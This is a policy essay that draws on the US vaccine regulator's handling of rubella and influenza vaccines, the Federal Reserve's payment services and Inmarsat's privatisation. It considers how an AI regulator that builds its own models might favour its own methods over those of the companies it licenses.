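Parkman's recollections suggest a less obvious kind of bias. In 2005 he called WI-38 stable and clean, and found it hard to imagine a furor over its use for rubella vaccine. He was answering a question about religious objections, so this may not have been his view in 1969. But he also told the Office of NIH History that his team had once tried growing rubella virus in WI-38. The virus grew only to modest levels and did not produce the effect he relied on to detect it, so "we weren't too much interested". That was a reasonable way to choose materials for his own experiments. But as a regulator, he might later find WI-38 unpromising without noticing that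 he had judged it by how well it suited his methods. Self-preference probably works this way more often than through deliberate favouritism.

The Division had handled polio differently. In *Life in vaccine science*, a 2017 interview, Plotkin describes how it directly compared three sets of weakened polio strains, all from outside laboratories. Albert Sabin's set did best on tests for damage to the nervous system and won the licence. Plotkin had worked on one of the losing sets, but he praised Sabin's thoroughness and did not complain about the Division. In the rubella case, by contrast, the comparisons in Merck's submission came from Merck and its university collaborators.

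Caution about human cells explains the Division's decisions better than loyalty to HPV-77 does, but an attachment to animal-cell methods would explain them about as well. Better evidence could help distinguish these explanations. If Division scientists had objected to human cells before Parkman arrived in 1963, HPV-77 cannot have been the original reason. Their treatment of human-cell vaccines against other diseases would also be informative, because they had no rubella strain to protect there. Letters to manufacturers might show whether officials named the tests that would satisfy them and accepted the results, or kept finding new objections. The opinions of colleagues who had no part in HPV-77 would also help.

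An AI regulator could create such evidence. If its scientists distrust an architecture, they could publish their reasons, and what results would change their minds, before anyone applies to use it. They would then find it harder to invent a new objection if an applicant produced those results.

### Influenza vaccines that failed the tests

The dispute that brought the Division down was about influenza. J. Anthony Morris, one of its scientists, argued that his unit's research had found no reliable proof that influenza vaccines worked, according to Bangor Daily News' *Vaccine expert J. Anthony Morris dies at 95* (2014). The Harvard Crimson's *Flu Flop* (1977), which is sympathetic to him, reports that he was left with only a small office and a telephone. He filed a grievance and made his case public. In June 1971, Senator Abraham Ribicoff asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's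 auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, to investigate the Division.

The result was GAO's 1972 report, *Problems Involving The Effectiveness Of Vaccines*. Auditors checked 221 lots of influenza vaccine that the Division had released between 1966 and 1968, and found that 130 had failed the Division's potency standard. For 115 of these, the manufacturer's own tests had shown the failure. The other 15 had passed the manufacturers' tests but failed the Division's. In September 1967 the Division released one lot although its own tests had put three strains at 0.8, 15 and 12 per cent of the required potency. The manufacturer's tests had found all three to be at least as potent as required.

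Officials replied that the Division used its tests to check whether manufacturers could test properly, not to decide on individual lots. They also said the test, which involved vaccinating mice and then infecting them, was unreliable. They had some grounds for this, since results for the same lot varied wildly. But when the head of the testing laboratory used a better method on 55 of the weak lots, 48 still failed. He had warned the Division's director in July 1968 against letting companies "make and sell poor influenza vaccines for another season".

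The Division's laboratories had narrowed the information gap, but what they learned often had no effect on its decisions. A regulator that spends heavily on tests should decide beforehand which results will stop a release and who may overrule them. GAO recommended that the Division hold back any lot that failed either the manufacturer's test or its own.

GAO also reported that, according to the Division's director, most doctors did not consider 75 of the 263 licensed products effective. The Division had licensed them all before 1962, when Congress began to require proof that drugs worked. Lawyers at its parent department had told it several times that the department could give it the power to apply this rule to vaccines. The director disagreed and wanted Congress to pass a new law. In July 1969 he gave another reason for not asking for the power. He was "quite reluctant" to give an opening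 to people who wanted to merge the Division with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulated drugs.

The director was protecting his agency's independence, even though this somewhat compromised its work. This conflict of interest is different from promotion, attachment or competition, and a regulator with no laboratory could have it too. A converted AI consortium might be especially prone to it, because governments would have only recently argued over whether the consortium should exist.

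GAO's findings are of little use for judging self-preference, since the Division had not invented the weak influenza vaccines. Morris's doubts about influenza vaccine were reasonable, though he was not clearly right. Division officials put its effectiveness at 50 to 60 per cent. One study at a military base found that it cut hospital admissions by 73 per cent, while others found little or no benefit. The Division's own director had questioned in print whether the vaccine had any detectable effect on the epidemics of 1957 and 1968. In 1972 a grievance panel reinstated Morris and censured the agency for harassing him. A regulator's laboratory is most useful when its findings are unwelcome to its managers, so the scientists who report such findings need protection from those managers.

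### What the transfer changed

In 1972 the government moved vaccine regulation to the FDA, where the Division became the Bureau of Biologics. In a January 1978 letter from the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, three senators attributed the transfer to Ribicoff's inquiry. The regulator left the NIH but kept its laboratories, and Meyer became the Bureau's director. The transfer was a much smaller change than the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, because the same organisation still did the research and issued the licences. In July 1976 the Bureau dismissed Morris, who had gone on to question the safety of other vaccines.

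The senators' letter asked GAO to look at the Bureau again, including how it treated dissent, whether its advisers were too close to manufacturers, and whether its research belonged at the NIH. GAO's *Answers to Questions on Selected FDA Bureau of Biologics' Regulation Activities* (1980) found that the Bureau was limited by a relatively weak scientific base for understanding vaccines and allergy products, the difficulty of running good clinical trials, and the large number of products on the market. The weak science may have been the field's fault as much as the Bureau's. Either way, the finding gives little support to the idea that the Bureau was doing too much research.

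### Reviewers who also do research

The FDA kept research and regulation together. At its Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, the Bureau's successor, some scientists both review companies' applications and run their own experiments. In *Advancing Public Health Using Regulatory Science to Enhance Development*, Kusinitz, Braunstein and Wilson (2017) argue that this research improves the center's decisions and helps it respond to public health emergencies. All three worked at the center, so they were defending their own arrangement.

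The argument for such "researcher-reviewers" is stronger for vaccines than for most drugs. A chemist can usually describe a pill's active ingredient completely, but vaccines are made by living cells, and a small change in how a company grows them can change the product. Somebody who has grown these cells is more likely to know where the process goes wrong. Parkman thought that reviewers who only read were cheaper than scientists and usually right, but sometimes missed things. He acknowledged that the FDA's drug reviewers had managed for years without laboratory scientists, but called this a specious argument for cutting the scientists from biologics. A frontier model is more like a vaccine than a pill in this respect, because its behaviour depends on details of training that no specification fully captures.

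The rubella case shows what a regulator's laboratory can contribute. In the mid-1960s, Parkman's group could test the blood of perhaps 20 or 30 people a week for rubella antibodies. In 1967 he, Meyer and their colleagues published a simpler test that could handle hundreds of samples a day, based on whether antibodies stop the virus from clumping red blood cells. Weibel and colleagues used this test in their comparison of the two vaccines, so a test from the Division's laboratory helped to retire the Division's own strain.

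The Division's test, however, could not measure theta and iota antibodies, which natural rubella infection also commonly produces. Weibel and colleagues found theta antibodies in 98 per cent of 82 children who had received RA 27/3, and iota antibodies in 80 per cent. Among 25 people who had received HPV-77 in earlier trials, 68 per cent had theta antibodies and 20 per cent had iota. They thought that RA 27/3's closer resemblance to natural infection went with longer-lasting antibodies and better resistance to reinfection. The two vaccines had looked almost equal by the simplest measure from the Division's test, which was whether a child had developed antibodies at all. A regulator that defined immunity by its own test would have missed part of what made the rival vaccine better.

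Research by Division staff also helped with influenza. They confirmed that the mouse test was unreliable, and late in 1968 the Division replaced it with one that measured the amount of virus in a vaccine. Over the next two years, manufacturers submitted only one lot below standard. The better test probably explains part of this, but the Division had also lowered its standard for 1969 to 75 per cent of its reference vaccine's strength.

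A laboratory can invent good tests without the power to issue licences. In 1976 Britain set up the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, a laboratory under a board that gave independent advice on biological medicines. Geoffrey Schild, who led its work on viral products, was largely responsible for a test of influenza vaccine strength. Minor (2018), in *Obituary*, counts that test among the few constants in the field. An AI regulator could likewise pay a separate body to develop its tests. The regulator's reviewers would then have less reason to defend those tests, but also less experience of how they fail.

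### Attachment without a product to sell

The Atomic Energy Commission was attached to its breeder reactor and had a large development programme to protect. Parkman and Meyer had no comparable programme, but their position still raised a serious question about their impartiality. Rules against financial conflicts would not have identified this conflict, because Parkman and Meyer gave the strain away.

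Giving HPV-77 away may have made the problem worse. Companies built their products on the strain, and the Division helped decide that American children should receive them. Anyone who later criticised the strain was therefore also criticising the regulator's advice to millions of parents. An AI safety lab could end up in the same position if it published a free method for making models safer and most licensees adopted it. When applicants used a different method, the lab's reviewers might demand more evidence for it than anyone had ever required for their own. They might also be slow to notice faults in their own method, because admitting one would call dozens of existing licences into question.

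Licensing results instead of methods would help here too. But if the same laboratory invented both the favoured technique and the test, somebody else should check that the test does not reward the technique for the wrong reasons. Outside scientists could also compare the methods, and the regulator could be required to reopen the question when they reported their findings. A licensing agency normally waits for applications, and in the 1970s that meant waiting for Merck. Officials who had read the evidence for RA 27/3 by 1973 could have told manufacturers they would welcome an application.

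The inventors' role is harder to settle. A rule barring them from decisions about their own technique and its rivals would, for HPV-77, have excluded some of the people who knew most about rubella, and eventually the head of the agency. The Division had hired Parkman for that knowledge. A regulator could still draw on inventors' knowledge by having them give written opinions that applicants can read and answer, and leaving the decision to someone else.

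## The Federal Reserve: a supervisor that competes with banks

Unlike the scientists who invented HPV-77, who had nothing to sell, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve or "Fed", sells payment services in competition with banks and supervises many of its customers and rivals. The Fed is therefore a much better test of this conflict of interest than the nuclear regulators, which showed little sign of commercial rivalry with their licensees. It is also a test of internal separation, because it kept its whole operation and adopted rules about prices, staff and information to keep the competition fair.

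The Fed's Board of Governors, a federal agency, writes rules for payments and oversees twelve regional Reserve Banks. The Reserve Banks examine banks and lend to them. They also clear cheques, run an automated clearing house (ACH) for small electronic payments such as wages and bills, and run Fedwire for large transfers. The Board also supervises the Reserve Banks' main rival in payments, The Clearing House, a company that large banks own and the only other operator of ACH and wire networks.

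### Charging what a private firm would charge

The Monetary Control Act of 1980 opened the Reserve Banks' services to all deposit-taking institutions and required the Fed to set and publish fees for them. Over the long run, the fees must cover all direct and indirect costs, plus the taxes a private firm would have had to pay and the profit it would have had to earn. The Fed defines "the long run" as ten years for established services. Under the Fed's pricing principles, the Board may set a fee below cost to keep a service available nationwide, but it must announce the decision.

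When a Reserve Bank credited one bank for a cheque before collecting the money from another, it was making an interest-free loan, a subsidy that would not appear on a price list. GAO (1985) reported that these advances averaged about $2.5 billion in early spring 1982. The Act required the Fed to start charging interest on them.

The Reserve Banks have another hidden advantage. They pay no sales tax and do not have to earn a commercial return for investors, so they could cover their own costs and still undercut an equally efficient company. The private sector adjustment factor adds the missing costs to their prices. Suppose a service costs $50 million a year to run and handles a billion payments, or 5 cents each. A private owner might need $20 million of shareholders' money to finance the equipment, and a return of 10 per cent a year before income tax would add $2 million. Interest and sales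 tax might add $1 million, and the service's share of the Board's own expenses another $1 million. That brings the total to $54 million, or 5.4 cents a payment. If a fifth of the payments then moved to a rival and the costs stayed the same, the price would have to rise to 6.75 cents.

GAO's *Payment Services* (2016) reports that for that year the Fed assumed $53.8 million of shareholders' money at a 9.8 per cent return, which came to $5.3 million. Board expenses, sales tax and a little interest brought the adjustment to $13.1 million. For 2026 the Federal Reserve (2025) set the adjustment at $34.1 million, roughly 7 per cent of what its established services had to recover.

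The result depends heavily on assumptions. In 2005 the Board stopped averaging three financial models to estimate the return shareholders would expect and used only one, which it considered simpler and more transparent. The adjustment that year was $90.8 million instead of the $161 million the old method would have produced. The finance professors GAO consulted thought the Fed's approach reasonable, but a competitor could reasonably have preferred the higher figure.

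Dividing shared costs also takes judgement. In 2014 about 78 per cent of the cost of the payment services came from national support, such as software, security and help desks. Accountants divide costs like these by formula. If a Reserve Bank pays $10,000 into its employees' retirement plan, a department with 1 per cent of the salaries bears $100. If that department spends 70 per cent of its effort on ACH and the rest on cheques, ACH bears $70 and cheques $30.

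### Keeping staff and secrets apart

The Federal Reserve (1984) adopted standards to stop its public powers from helping it sell payment services. Staff responsible for those services may not also be responsible for monetary policy, bank supervision or lending, or make policy in those areas. Supervisors must treat a bank the same whether it buys the Fed's services, competes with them or does neither. They may discuss those services with a bank only when their supervisory work requires it. Payments staff may talk to a bank about supervision only in general terms or from public information.

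Supervisors may pass confidential information to payments staff for only three reasons: to fulfil an important supervisory objective, to preserve the integrity of the payment system, or to protect the Reserve Bank's assets. Senior managers must approve each disclosure, and only people who need the information may receive it. The third reason matters because staff who run a bank's account may need to know that the bank is in trouble.

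The largest exception to the separation between departments is that a Reserve Bank's president and first vice president may be responsible for both sides. Enforcement is mostly internal. Each Reserve Bank has auditors who report to its directors, the Board's staff carry out reviews, and one Board member investigates complaints. Congress and its auditors provide the outside check.

GAO found an example of commercial pressure on these rules. Payments sales staff had suggested linking other Fed applications more closely to the system banks use to make payments, so that customers could move between them easily. A July 2015 memorandum reminded staff that the Fed had kept them apart on purpose. The Fed kept to the rule, but the sales staff had seen the separation as an inconvenience to customers, and sales staff at an AI regulator would probably see similar rules the same way.

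Before significantly changing the Fed's services or prices, the Board must also ask whether the change would seriously harm competitors because of the Fed's special legal powers. If so, the Board must weigh the harm against the benefits and look for a way to reduce the harm.

### The 2016 review

In an earlier study ordered by Congress, GAO (2000) examined the Fed's conflicts of interest and found no evidence of inadequate separation. For the 2016 review, GAO analysed costs and revenues from 1996 to 2015, read the Fed's policies and audits, and interviewed 34 market participants, including banks, credit unions and competitors. It did not test the cost-accounting controls in detail.

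GAO concluded that the Fed's presence had lowered prices for many customers, but its figures are less clear than that:

| Service | Change in what customers paid the Fed | Main cause or context |
|---|---|---|
| Cheques | From 16 cents each in 2007 to about 2.5 cents in 2014 | Banks began exchanging images instead of paper |
| ACH | From 0.46 cents each in 2005 to 0.44 cents in 2014 | Large customers gained more than small ones |
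| Wire transfers | Up 76 per cent from 2005 to 2014 | The Fed upgraded its system |

Most of the fall in cheque prices came from technology, and wire transfers became more expensive despite the competition. Better evidence of the Fed's effect on prices comes from competitors, who told GAO that they used the Fed's published prices as a baseline. One company said most large banks tried to keep their cheque-processing prices about 10 per cent below the Fed's. This shows that the Fed influenced prices, but a published price can also let rivals charge just under it when they could charge less. GAO could not observe the market without the Fed, and thought it was unclear how the Fed's withdrawal would affect prices.

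The Fed was losing market share to its rivals, not driving them out. Between 2001 and 2013, its share of ACH payments sent fell from 86 to 49 per cent. Its share of wire transfers fell from about 64 per cent in 2001 to 51 per cent in 2015. The Clearing House nevertheless complained that the Fed's prices left private operators too little profit to pay for research.

GAO found the Fed's cost accounting system detailed and generally sound in design, but no outside accountant had tested it thoroughly since 1984. The Fed had also left out some costs that its rivals bore. The Clearing House estimated that the Board's new risk standards had raised its operating costs by 10 per cent. The standards required the company to plan how it would recover from a financial failure or close down in an orderly way. The Fed did not prepare such a plan for Fedwire, since the central bank would stand behind the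 service, and did not add the cost of one to its prices. It did include the cost of holding six months' expenses in reserve, which added $265,000 to the 2016 adjustment.

GAO recommended that the Fed consider expanding the adjustment to include the costs of closure planning and of complying with anti-money-laundering rules, and that it periodically pay for independent tests of its accounting. The Fed agreed to consider adding those costs and to commission an outside review. In the Fed's notice for 2026, the adjustment still consists of financing costs, sales tax and Board expenses, with no separate item for either cost.

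Of the 24 customers and competitors whom GAO asked about the Fed's multiple roles, 19 raised no concerns. One payments company said Fed staff had told some banks that sending too few payments through either of the two ACH networks could become a supervisory issue. Another institution said the Fed's payments staff had hinted at bad consequences when it moved its cheque business elsewhere. The institution said the Fed later became its main supervisor and had done nothing improper. Board staff recalled one complaint from a competitor in five years, which alleged that a Fed salesperson had told a bank that buying the Fed's services would help it meet regulatory requirements. The Board lacked the details to investigate but reminded sales staff of the rules.

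Nobody proved these allegations. One complaint in five years is reassuring, but a bank has an obvious reason not to accuse its supervisor. The alleged sales pitch also needed no confidential information, so confidentiality rules could not have prevented it. A customer who knows that the seller's colleagues inspect banks may feel the same pressure without any hint. An AI regulator that sold access to its models would have the same advantage over its licensees, even if everyone on its staff behaved well.

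### FedNow

Instant payments reach the recipient's account within seconds, at any hour. The Clearing House opened a network for them, called RTP, in November 2017. By then the Fed had been discussing faster payments with the industry for several years. In 2018 it said it might build its own network. It decided to do so in August 2019 and opened the network, called FedNow, in July 2023.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Payment System Policy Issues* identifies the main question as whether the Fed should enter a market that private companies were already developing. Any bank with a Fed account would be able to join the Fed's network. Critics thought the Fed would do more harm than good. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the 2018 announcement had stalled RTP's expansion, because few banks signed up afterwards, and that banks would face large fixed costs for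 each network they joined. Fed staff had already conceded to GAO that having two ACH operators raised the market's total costs, but they also saw benefits in competition, including a backup for large banks that could use two wire networks.

Another critique, the American Action Forum's *How The Federal Reserve's Automated Clearing House Informs The Fed's Proposed Real-Time* (2019), draws on the Fed's record, claiming that twenty years of ACH price cuts without matching savings undercut private providers and favoured the largest banks. If the Fed had been selling below cost, its accounts should show losses. According to GAO, ACH recovered at least 93 per cent of its costs in every year from 2007 to 2015 except 2014, when the Fed wrote off nearly $32 million on a suspended computer project. The accusation can therefore be right only if the accounts are wrong, which is harder to rule out than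 it should be because they lack outside testing.

FedNow is still small. The Federal Reserve counted 5,140,518 payments from January to August 2025, whereas Americans made more than 287 million wire transfers in 2012. The Fed forecast FedNow operating expenses of $235.1 million for all of 2025, or about $30 per payment at the January-to-August pace. It charges banks no participation fee and nothing for their first 2,500 payments a month, and it intends to keep these discounts through 2026.

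The ten-year test does not yet apply to FedNow, which the Fed reports separately from its established services and expects to take longer than ten years to recover its costs. The Fed's reasoning is sensible, since a payment network is of little use until many banks have joined, and few would join if the first ones had to pay the full cost. The Board also concluded that the discounts were fair because private companies commonly offer them on new services. But a private company could match the Fed's discounts only if its owners accepted years of losses. The cost rule therefore restrains the Fed least when it enters a market, which is when competitors most need protection.

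The Fed's entry may have slowed RTP but did not close it. *What RTP and FedNow rule changes mean for cross-border payments* (Munk, 2026) describes both networks taking small steps into international transfers. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) completed a rule that lets banks use intermediaries to send money through FedNow. Other banks can now handle the foreign part of a transfer while FedNow processes the American part, according to *Federal Reserve Finalizes Rule Allowing Intermediaries in FedNow Cross-Border Payments* (EconoTimes, 2026). The rule may well be good for customers, but the Board also widened the market for the Reserve Banks' own product.

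### What the public gets from a public competitor

The Fed's service to small institutions is a better argument for keeping its payment services than its prices are. GAO found that about 94 per cent of the institutions receiving ACH payments through the Fed had less than $1 billion in assets. Small credit unions paid the Fed an average of $1,672 in 2014 to receive these payments. The Clearing House said it had trouble winning such customers because they would save too little by switching. One small bank told GAO that private services might be much cheaper, but it stayed with the Fed to avoid depending on a private provider.

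At least six of the twelve competitors GAO interviewed wanted the Fed to compete less, and several suggested that it become a provider of last resort. Fed staff replied that large customers would then leave and small ones would have to pay for the whole system. That argument is sound for a network with high fixed costs, but it doesn't carry over easily to frontier models. If small countries or universities could not afford access, a regulator could require licensees to serve them, or governments could buy access for them. Neither option would require a public laboratory.

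Another benefit of the cost rule is that it shows when a public service has outlived its purpose. A committee of the Federal Reserve (1998) considered a "liquidation" scenario, in which the Fed would set a date for leaving the cheque and ACH businesses and help customers find other providers. The committee decided that leaving would cause disruption for little gain. Since then Americans have written far fewer cheques. For 2026 the Fed doubled its highest monthly participation fee for cheques, from $550 to $1,100, and still expected the service to recover only 95 per cent of its costs. It asked the public about the service's future, and in November 2026 it announced changes to streamline the service (Federal Reserve, 2026). A regulator whose laboratory relied on a general grant could avoid such questions for much longer.

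Competing with banks gives the Fed direct knowledge of the business, which is the benefit most relevant to the case for an AI regulator that builds models. This experience seems to have helped with cheques. The Fed supported the law that made electronic cheque images practical, and the Reserve Banks helped the industry adopt them. One payments company pointed out to GAO that the Fed had done this even though its own market share fell.

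But the Fed did not learn from running payment services what its rules cost other companies. It did not have to pay for a closure plan, and it struggled to estimate what banks spent on anti-money-laundering checks for cheques, partly because the banks did not record that cost separately. An AI regulator would learn from its laboratory how burdensome a precaution was only if the laboratory had to meet the same licence conditions as everyone else, preferably under an outside inspector. Central banks elsewhere also manage with less direct experience. A 2003 study of 13 foreign jurisdictions, cited by GAO, found that 11 central banks ran networks for large payments, but only those of Belgium and Germany also ran cheque and small-payment networks.

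### Secrets that a rival can use at once

The Fed's controls work as well as they do partly because payments are easy to count and everyone understands what the services are for. An outside accountant could trace that $10,000 pension contribution through the books. A frontier laboratory would be much harder to price. If it needed $100 billion of capital, each percentage point of assumed return would change the adjustment by $1 billion a year. The Fed assumes that its payment services are about as risky as the average listed company, but nobody could confidently assume the same of an AI developer. A single training run might produce both a model for sale and evidence for new safety standards, with no obvious way to divide the cost between them. And because developers replace their models so often, the laboratory could call each one a new service and never face a ten-year test.

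Confidential information is a more serious problem. A supervisor's file on a bank might describe bad loans or weak managers, which would be of limited use to a competitor in cheque clearing. An application for an AI licence might explain an architecture, a source of training data or a method that had taken years to find. A rival developer could use any of these immediately. Even a remark that some approach was not worth trying could save the regulator's laboratory months of work. If the laboratory adopted a similar method a year later, the licensee could not easily tell whether its idea had been copied.

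The Fed's exceptions would be dangerous for an AGI regulator that also builds models. They allow supervisors to share confidential information for an important supervisory purpose, and a newly discovered danger in a licensee's model would qualify. The regulator's laboratory would need to know about the danger to avoid creating it in its own models, but explaining it might reveal how the licensee built the model. If the head of the regulator could run both supervision and the laboratory, as a Reserve Bank president can run both supervision and services that compete with banks, one person would know every licensee's plans and choose the laboratory's next project.

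Companies may avoid sharing ideas with a regulator that could compete with them, even if no one has broken a rule. When the Fed invited the industry to help plan faster payments, one large bank refused to take part because it believed the agreement would give the Fed ownership of ideas from the discussions. Fed staff told GAO that the bank had misread the terms, and the Fed narrowed them in March 2016. Three years later, the Fed decided to build a faster payments network itself. The bank may have been wrong about the agreement, but it had reason to treat the Fed as a possible competitor. An AI developer with more valuable secrets would be even more cautious.

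An AI regulator that kept a full frontier lab would therefore need stricter rules than the Fed's. The regulatory side and the lab would need separate heads, and staff who had read applications should wait several years before joining the lab. The lab could deposit dated records of its research with an outside body before each application arrived, so it could later prove it had reached an idea first. When a safety warning had to pass between the two sides, someone outside both could remove the design details. Under these rules, the lab would pass on little of what it learned by building except through formal reports, which it could also send if it were a fully separate organisation.

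## Inmarsat: selling the business and keeping the oversight

Inmarsat, a treaty organisation, ran the satellites that ships used to telephone the shore and call for help. In April 1999 its member states moved the satellites and the business into a company, and kept a small intergovernmental body to check that the company still carried distress calls. That body, now called the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), later had to assess the company's first rival. This full separation is the nearest international example of divestment, although Inmarsat had not regulated anyone before it gave up its satellites.

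The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, wanted satellites for a worldwide distress system. Governments adopted the treaty creating Inmarsat in 1976, and service began in 1982. Sagar (1998), in *The Privatization of Inmarsat*, calls it a form of co-operative. Each member state named a public or private telecommunications body, known as a signatory, which put up capital and shared in running the business. Sagar was a senior attorney at Inmarsat and knew the bargaining well, but he wrote a few months before the transfer and could not report its results.

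### Why the members gave up the business

For its first ten years Inmarsat was the only global operator of mobile satellite services. By 1993 Iridium and Globalstar, two American ventures, were planning satellite networks for handheld phones. Inmarsat wanted a handheld service too but could not finance it. The rules required every signatory to contribute in proportion to its share, and some refused. As a treaty organisation, Inmarsat could not raise money from outside investors or give its signatories limited liability, so they risked losing more than they had invested. Some members also thought that a body with tax exemptions and a secure income from shipping would compete unfairly.

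Inmarsat's Council, where the signatories made business decisions, therefore put the handheld project into a separate company, ICO, and kept a minority stake. This created a competitor in some of Inmarsat's own markets. In 1996 the Council also turned down a satellite navigation service because many signatories would not invest more.

The members considered four structures:

- Inmarsat could carry on as before and put new services into a subsidiary. Few members wanted this, because it looked likely to produce another ICO.
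- It could remain a treaty organisation with better rules on finance and management. Some important members thought this did too little.
- It could become a corporation created by treaty. Lawyers doubted that courts everywhere would respect its investors' limited liability.
- It could become an ordinary company under national law, with a treaty body to oversee its public duties.

Wealthy countries with large investments and privatised telephone industries wanted Inmarsat to become a company. A group of large, small and developing countries preferred to keep the treaty organisation, where each had an equal vote in the Assembly. Some feared that a profit-seeking company would decide their markets weren't worth serving. In 1997 the Council was deadlocked for six months, partly over whether to require the company to sell shares to the public.

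The fourth structure won after concessions to both sides. The company would aim for a public share offering within about two years. Its board would have up to fifteen directors, three of them representing smaller shareholders or developing countries. No investor could hold more than 15 per cent, except the American signatory, which already had about 22. The ground station operators, most of them signatories, got a five-year promise that the company would supply them at falling cost and not compete with them. Sagar thought the promise might hold the company back, but the operators would not agree to the restructuring without it.

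The members gave up the business because a treaty organisation was bad at raising capital and slow to decide, not because they wanted fair regulation. An AI consortium that needed hundreds of billions of dollars for its next training run might sell its laboratory for similar reasons, whatever its members thought about a regulator's impartiality. They would also want a good price. Sagar describes maximising the value of their shares as a vital aim for many Inmarsat signatories, and a buyer will pay more for a business that faces little competition.

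### A share, a contract and a treaty

The signatories exchanged their stakes in Inmarsat for shares in a new holding company, with no cash changing hands. An operating company under English law received all the assets. Neither company had the treaty body's tax privileges or legal immunities. Ratifying the changes would have taken years, so the member states agreed to apply them provisionally from 1999. According to IMSO, the changes formally entered into force in July 2001, and the old organisation's assets were not fully privatised until the end of 2003.

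The exchange of shares left many member states overseeing a company that their own telephone operators partly owned. An AI consortium that paid its members in shares would create the same conflict of interest, with much more money at stake. It could avoid this by selling the business for cash, or by setting a deadline for members to sell their shares.

The treaty body kept control over the company's public duties through a special share and a contract. The share let the treaty body veto changes to the parts of the company's constitution that protected the distress service. English courts could enforce the contract, called the public services agreement, by ordering the company to perform its obligations.

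The amended treaty, IMSO's *Convention on the International Mobile Satellite Organization*, still relies on such contracts. IMSO must sign one with every provider of satellite distress services, include whatever duties to provide information it needs, and treat providers fairly and consistently. The treaty gives IMSO no power to fine a company or enter its premises.

Inmarsat, which now belongs to the American company Viasat, signed a new contract in September 2025. Under IMSO's *Public Services Agreement* (2025), the company must supply the technical information IMSO needs, report unexpected interruptions within 24 hours, and hold regular drills, with IMSO present, to prove it can restore a failed service. It must consult IMSO before changing the relevant technical standards and follow IMSO's decision. To leave the distress system, it must give at least five years' notice and get IMO's endorsement.

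If the company falls short, IMSO first tries to settle the matter informally, then sends a warning letter, and then a letter of non-compliance with a deadline. If that fails, IMSO recommends that IMO attach conditions to, suspend or withdraw its recognition of the service. IMO's decision is final. Both letters are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often IMSO has sent them.

Withdrawing recognition would have been a weak threat in 1999, because Inmarsat was the only recognised provider and ships would have lost their satellite distress service. IMSO's threat became more believable once there was a second provider. A regulator that sells its laboratory to a single buyer could be in the same position as IMSO in 1999 if governments and hospitals came to depend on the buyer's models.

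### Could IMSO judge a rival?

That provider was Iridium. Its satellites fly in low orbits and pass messages to one another, whereas Inmarsat's are geostationary, staying above the same point on the equator. The United States submitted Iridium's application to IMO, and a sub-committee reviewed it in mid-2014, according to Marine Link's *Iridium GMDSS Application Reviewed by IMO* (2014). That November, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee asked IMSO for a technical assessment. The United States, Iridium's home country, and the United Kingdom, Inmarsat's, had jointly proposed IMSO for the job, so both governments evidently trusted it to be fair.

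IMSO brought in the expertise it lacked to assess Iridium. Its *Recognition of Iridium mobile satellite system as GMDSS service provider* (2015) lists three independent consultants, from France, Turkey and the United Kingdom, and two experts lent by Russia and China. A former deputy head of IMSO directed the work, and two of IMSO's technical officers took part. The team read the technical documents and visited Iridium's sites in the United States twice.

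The assessors ran some tests themselves. They placed calls of different priority, and the network correctly interrupted the less urgent ones every time. They also sent five test alerts with an emergency button, and four got through. They could not tell whether the network or the test device had caused the failure, and they asked for evidence of a better success rate before IMO's final decision.

The assessors relied on Iridium's own figures for reliability over time. The company's machines continually dialled through the network, and 99.16 per cent of their calls succeeded over 30 days. IMO required the network to be available 99.9 per cent of the time. The assessors accepted Iridium's measure as a substitute because the standard formula did not suit the network's design, and they expected new satellites to close the gap.

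The assessors' most useful finding came from studying the design. All of Iridium's distress traffic passed through one switching centre in Tempe, Arizona. The backup site was five miles away, had about 80 per cent of the necessary equipment and might not be ready for five years. The centre had never failed completely since 1999, so its record would not have revealed the danger, but the assessors called the arrangement an unacceptable risk. The United States replied that IMO's written criteria did not include a backup centre. IMSO conceded in *Implementation of the Recognized GMDSS Services by Iridium* (2018) that the criteria did not directly require one, but still made a tested backup in a different location a condition of starting service.

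IMSO had owned no satellites for sixteen years when it found this weakness. A body still running a network might have judged better, but the two can't be compared because Inmarsat never had to assess a rival while it owned satellites. The assessors also got unusually good access. After they signed non-disclosure agreements, Iridium showed them its communication protocols, its business plans and satellites in its laboratory. An applicant has good reason to be helpful, but Iridium would probably have shown much less to an organisation that still sold satellite calls.

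The process took nearly five and a half years from the sub-committee's review, although IMO had expected in its guidance that recognition would take two to three years at worst. After a first report in November 2015, IMO's committee agreed in May 2016 that it could recognise Iridium if the company met the remaining criteria. IMSO then did a second assessment. Riviera's *IMO is divided over GMDSS recognition of Iridium* reports that many delegations were satisfied with it, but that member states still disagreed. The committee recognised Iridium on 24 May 2018 in IMO's *Resolution MSC.451(99)* (2018). IMSO signed the letter of compliance, which allowed the service to begin, on 19 December 2019, according to SatNews' *Formal Authorization Received by Iridium from IMSO to Provide GMDSS Service* (2020).

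### Rules written around the first provider

Much of the delay came from rules that assumed Inmarsat's technology. IMSO's assessors pointed out in 2015 that IMO had drafted its criteria when only geostationary systems could provide the service, and they recommended a review. One criterion called for drills in replacing a failed satellite, which made little sense for a network of 66 constantly moving satellites. IMSO proposed drills for Iridium's ground stations and control centres instead. The panel that coordinated safety broadcasts was named after an Inmarsat trademark. The treaty on safety at sea also referred to Inmarsat by name until 1 January 2020, so before then no ship could use an Iridium terminal to meet its requirements.

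Other rules were circular. The United States' *Recognition of Iridium mobile satellite system in the GMDSS* (2015) objected that a provider could meet some criteria only if it was already in the system. For example, Iridium could not connect to every rescue centre until those centres had a reason to connect to it. The paper proposed admitting Iridium in principle and leaving final recognition until later, which is roughly what happened.

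According to Professional Mariner, IMSO's experts also reviewed Inmarsat's new service, Fleet Safety. IMO recognised it on the same day as Iridium, but Inmarsat did not need a separate letter of compliance, while Iridium waited another nineteen months for one. The difference may have been reasonable, since Inmarsat already had a contract with IMSO and working links to rescue centres. Even so, it shows that an existing provider can add a service more easily than a new one can enter the market.

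The criteria showed self-preference even though IMSO had no satellites to favour, and IMSO itself drew attention to the bias. The preference for geostationary satellites survived in treaties, formulas and manuals long after the business had gone. An AI regulator that sold its laboratory would likewise keep the standards it had written while it owned one. If those standards assumed its own architecture, they would still do so after the sale, and the buyer would benefit.

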